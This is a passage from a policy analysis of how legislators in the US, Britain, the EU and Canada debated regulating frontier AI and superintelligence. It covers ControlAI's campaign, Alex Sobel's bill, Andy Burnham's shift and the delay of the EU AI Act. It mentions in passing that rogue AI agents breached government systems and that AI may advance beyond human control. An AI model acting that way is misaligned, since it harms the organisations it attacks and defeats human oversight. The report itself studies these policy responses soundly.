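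Coxon and the executives who called for a slowdown, none of whom were legislators, started much of the public discussion in September, and members of Congress joined it. Barberá and colleagues found a similar pattern in tweets by members of Congress, who followed their supporters more than they led them. Members' later proposals are therefore better evidence of their own influence than their first posts.

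### Effects short of law

Hawley's and Blumenthal's letters put on public record what Congress wanted to know. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Hawley's letter. A full answer to the senators would have been a small but real result, especially if it helped a committee check the company's account of the incident. From January, Democratic chairs can follow such letters with subpoenas.

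Members also made requests of the executive branch. Schumer asked the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models, controlling chip exports and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Over the past year, Van Hollen led calls for the Federal Aviation Administration to pause a new AI tool for managing air traffic until the agency had tested it further. That request concerned one tool at one agency, so officials could act on it without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

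The White House accord was the main commitment companies made. If they keep it, the public gets some protection earlier than a law could have provided, but the accord may leave the public worse off than no accord if its main effect is to convince members of Congress that they can wait. Judging the accord requires finding out what the companies did differently after signing.

OpenAI's public support for mandatory rules may also be useful to Klobuchar, or whoever takes up the bill next, because they can quote it if the company later opposes testing. But a company can support mandatory rules in general and still object to almost any particular one, much as a senator can support guardrails and still block a bill.

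### Failure or preparation?

There is a straightforward case that the public debate failed. Senators were discussing a bill they might introduce within days, but three weeks later the negotiations had stalled. The House went home. Cruz expressed alarm on television but later objected to a safety bill, and Trump offered an accord in place of a law. Members of both parties could return to their voters having made strong statements about AI without having voted on frontier models. David Mayhew's account of position-taking predicts roughly this result.

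The publicity may have done some harm. Trump's posts made support for a bill look like disloyalty, and Democrats could campaign on his refusal to act. Cruz and Klobuchar might have finished a modest bill with less attention, but the disagreement with Cantwell over testing was substantial, and when Coxon resigned, the negotiators had already been working for at least six weeks without publishing a text.

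The case for preparation depends on what Congress does next year. Several Democrats published proposals after the warnings, and some Republicans said publicly that they did not share Trump's view. Democrats then won the power to schedule hearings and markups. Schumer's spokesperson has promised "comprehensive legislation", and the committees will have several drafts to work from.

This reading fits the proposals better than it fits the posts. A committee could turn Cantwell's framework into a bill in January, but it couldn't do that with Kelly's call for Washington to wake up. This reading would be more convincing if the new committees marked up a bill with mandatory testing or a ban on recursive self-improvement by the middle of 2027. The first reading would be more convincing if they mostly investigated Nvidia.

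The bill would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Hawley and Kennedy are obvious people to ask, since each has a bill of his own, but Hawley wants the government to test models and Kennedy wants companies to control the off switch. Even if Democrats won over both of them and two other Republicans, Trump could veto the bill.

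## Debates in Britain, the European Union and other countries

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful AI models, then won a large majority. By October 2026 it had still not introduced the law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). In the United States, most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a committee chair can block them. A British government with a majority faces neither obstacle, so Labour's delay suggests that these obstacles may not be the main reason Congress has not regulated frontier models.

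### A campaign for signatures

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in late 2024 and asking them to sign a short statement. Those who sign it note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also say superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

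By May 5, 2026, 125 UK legislators had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so about 7 percent of the 650 MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include a former Conservative minister for AI and a former Labour defence secretary.

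The statement was easier to sign than its mention of extinction suggests. It doesn't call for a ban, its first sentence only reports what other people have said, and its last sentence let a Labour MP ask his own government to honor its manifesto.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest at winning support. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" on climate change, shows what a successful campaign can look like. It got 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion, and about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A climate bill was on the government's program within 18 months of the launch and became law in 2008. ControlAI had been at work for about as long by May 2026, with far fewer MPs and no government bill.

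### What members said in private

Leticia García Martínez, who led many of ControlAI's briefings, has published two accounts of them. The first, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers meetings up to May 2025. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Many legislators welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

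Some members doubted that they needed to act. One said a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" Others asked how anyone could manage such a powerful technology when governments hadn't even removed suicide videos from the internet. Some suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, much as Ted Cruz and other Republicans suspect them of seeking favorable rules.

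García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them to legislators in person. She recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and staff warned her early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing her to colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Party mattered less than she had expected. One legislator interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

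These are a campaigner's recollections of people who had agreed to meet her, so they can't show what Parliament as a whole thinks. García Martínez knows that politicians are polite to visitors, so she treats a signature as better evidence than a compliment. About a third of the legislators in her first account signed. lgonza later put the rate at nearly half of those who had not already supported the campaign. The pattern fits Adam Zelizer's finding that legislators take cues from well-informed colleagues. But García Martínez also thinks deepfakes and the speed of AI progress made members more receptive, which would have made later meetings easier even without colleagues' influence.

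Much of Britain's public debate on superintelligence began in private, with an outside group called ControlAI. But ControlAI had little access to ministers, who could introduce a government bill. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza notes that the two counts aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary parliamentarians.

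### Debates in both Houses

Superintelligence came up in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In the first, on January 8, one peer urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent it from being built in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international halt to developing superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

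Other peers disagreed. One said most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", while British companies were already in a "global battle" (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*). Lord Leong, answering for the government on February 3, cited an earlier forecast, saying some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament).

The peers don't fit easily into David Mayhew's account of position-taking, because they never face an election. Some may want publicity or their party's approval, but at least some legislators will evidently talk about superintelligence when they have no votes to gain.

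MPs called for a ban on superintelligence during debates in December 2025, according to García Martínez. One debate that month, on AI safety, was held in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, and dealt mostly with existing harms. The first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI was due on November 19, 2026, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for binding rules. By then AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. The debate was to use time set aside for backbenchers, members who hold no ministerial post, and such debates don't oblige ministers to act.

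### Alex Sobel's amendment and bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, tried twice in 2026 to turn the campaign into law. In March he proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In July he asked again for the power, this time from the Lords, in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

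On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, five days after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced theirs. ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. They also wanted him to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government rejected the bill.

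The refusal mattered because bills without government backing usually have little chance of becoming law, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel acknowledged in July that his bill might not bring about an international agreement by itself, but wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Much of the bill's purpose was thus to announce a position. Ministers were, however, "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

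### The bill that ministers promised

Ministers kept putting off questions about their own AI bill. One told the Lords in November 2025 that he could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd said the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). When asked again in July, under a new prime minister, the government offered a "regulation for growth Bill" instead (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

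The government made its fullest case for relying on existing measures after the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on September 7, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that known security measures and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also cited new money for responding to rogue agents, and the cyber bill, which makes critical services such as hospitals and power companies manage threats to their systems.

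But Narayan also said that all the organizations the agents affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. That weakens his case for the cyber bill, because the bill mainly regulates organizations that might be attacked. The controls that failed in the summer belonged to the developers, and no British law required developers of frontier models to have them.

Committee chairs pressed the minister, Narayan, on this. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked in a letter three days earlier whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, wrote on September 16 to ask about the government's policy on regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he had published an op-ed in the *Times* and enclosed a copy.

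Byrne's committee then questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on October 13, followed by representatives of four AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), the committee's report published on November 18, identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. For example, the government had no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to stop a dangerous one, and developers did not have to report incidents. The committee, which has members from three parties, recommended new laws, but a British select committee can't amend a bill or make ministers introduce one.

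Narayan's tone had changed somewhat by October 12. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and added that the government would not "look to law alone". That leaves ministers to decide what is necessary, and Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that they hadn't agreed how far the rules should go.

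The government did act on more immediate harms. Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a social media ban for children under 16. Parliament also gave ministers power to make AI safety rules, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found they had not used it by mid-October. The US Congress also acted on sexual deepfakes before frontier models, so the American system can't fully explain why deepfakes came first.

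### What changed Burnham's mind?

On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", because systems might soon improve themselves in ways people could not control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He also wanted developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and everyone to keep AI away from "bad actors".

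Judged on the four questions about timing, specific requests, other causes and comparable cases, the campaigners deserve some credit, but not much. The statement, the Lords debates, Sobel's bill and Byrne's report all came before Burnham's announcement. Sobel and the letter's signatories had asked for AI to be a priority of the G20 presidency, and it now is. But they wanted an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, while Burnham's principles would allow a company to build it if people stayed in control.

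In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne told Burnham that Burnham's principles echoed the committee's report. Both cover incident reporting and independent checks, but the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham offered his principles as the start of an international conversation. The one change to legislation that Self mentions is an amendment to the cyber bill, which commits the government only to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. Sobel had wanted to use the same bill to let ministers shut down AI systems.

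Burnham had several other reasons to speak. He credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and a letter received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Hackers using AI tools had also recently attacked the department that pays benefits and pensions. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the national cyber agency in November than in the previous six months combined.

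More than 100 legislators had backed the campaign's main request, that the government keep its promise of binding regulation by early 2026, but the government had not done so. After a summer of incidents and a warning from his own officials, the prime minister changed his position within months. The incidents and the institute's advice probably did more to change his position than the campaign did, though the campaign may have made it easier for him to talk about loss of control without sounding strange, and it gave ministers a bill they could borrow from.

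### The European Parliament's steady story

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union passed a broad AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT came out before the European Parliament approved the act in March 2024.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. They examined who was presented as a hero, who was supposed to benefit, and what the documents proposed. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that these narratives barely changed, even after ChatGPT's release. Throughout, the documents expressed confidence that people could govern AI effectively and called for coordinated rules.

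The law changed more than the narratives did. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Parliament added some in 2023, and the final act includes a chapter on these models. Members could apparently apply an old argument for regulation to a new technology. Neither a study of narratives alone nor a count of speeches would show that the law had changed.

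In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed transcripts of speeches given from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, both by hand and with software that finds patterns in language. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mainly because members talked more about ethics and regulation.

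This is compatible with Goldmann and Plümer's finding, since members can talk about AI far more often and still describe it the same way. The two studies also used different material, speeches in one and parliamentary documents in the other.

Suter and colleagues found clear national differences. Members of Congress emphasized defense, while Singapore's legislators connected AI with economic innovation and preparing workers. The European Parliament focused on ethical governance. Swiss legislators said relatively little about AI, and mostly discussed regulating it. The American emphasis matches Congress's AI lawmaking, most of which has gone through the annual defense bill. But the study compares only speeches, so it can't show whether they led to the legislation or both came from the same national priorities.

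### Delaying the AI Act

By 2025, the EU debate was about how soon to apply the AI Act, which had already become law. Companies asked for a pause, which the Commission ruled out in July. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Supporters in the Parliament called the delay practical help for European business. Critics on the left said it would weaken people's protections under pressure from the industry.

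The European Parliament backed the delay in March 2026 but added a ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs without their consent. In May, its negotiators and the national governments kept a ban on such tools and agreed on new dates: December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The ban is a better example of public pressure changing a law than anything in the British case. It followed an outcry in January over sexualized images of real women made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and addressed that harm. Members could also add the ban to the bill that delayed the deadline. If that bill had not passed by August, the old deadline would have applied, so governments and companies had a strong reason to accept an addition they might otherwise have resisted.

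### Canada

ControlAI has also campaigned in Canada. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* says the group's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and Max Tegmark, who had raised the subject at Chuck Schumer's forum in 2023.

A Canadian statement calls for negotiating an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists signatures from Liberal and Conservative MPs, and from a Bloc Québécois member on behalf of his party's MPs. The statement drew wider support than Sanders and Casar found for their ban in Congress, although signing a statement commits a legislator to less than sponsoring a bill with prison terms.

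The hearings put the testimony of the campaign's witnesses on the formal record but didn't produce a ban. Canada's earlier attempt at a broad AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was a government bill introduced in 2022. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was preparing to resign, had the parliamentary session ended, a decision in which the legislators studying the bill had no say.

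### Who controls the timetable

| Legislature | Who decides which bills get time | What an ordinary member can do |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Committee chairs and each chamber's leaders | Introduce bills, offer amendments in committee and, in the Senate, block fast passage |
| British Parliament | Mostly ministers | Question ministers, propose amendments and introduce bills that rarely get time |
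| European Parliament | The Commission proposes laws; the Parliament then schedules its own work on them | Amend the Commission's proposals and help negotiate the final text |
| Canadian Parliament | Mostly ministers | Much the same as in Britain |

Public statements can help a British backbencher by showing ministers that a law would be popular or that the government's own MPs are restless. But ministers can ignore 125 signatures with little political risk if the signatories don't threaten to vote against something the government needs. In July 2025, by contrast, Marsha Blackburn's single vote could threaten the ban on state AI laws, because Republicans had only a few votes to spare.

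The same concentration of power would let Britain act much faster than the United States. If Burnham decided his principles belonged in law, he could introduce a bill and expect his majority to pass it, whereas a US president who changed his mind would still need the votes of 60 senators. Britain's lack of an AI bill is therefore better evidence of what its governments wanted than the lack of a US law is of what Congress wants.

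Members of the European Parliament have more influence than British backbenchers once the Commission has proposed a law. They don't have to keep a government in office, so party leaders have less control over them, and the Commission can't pass its proposal without their votes. A member who complains about the AI Act in an interview can offer an amendment on the same point while the text can still be changed. Sobel could also offer an amendment, but he needed the government's agreement to get it into the cyber bill.
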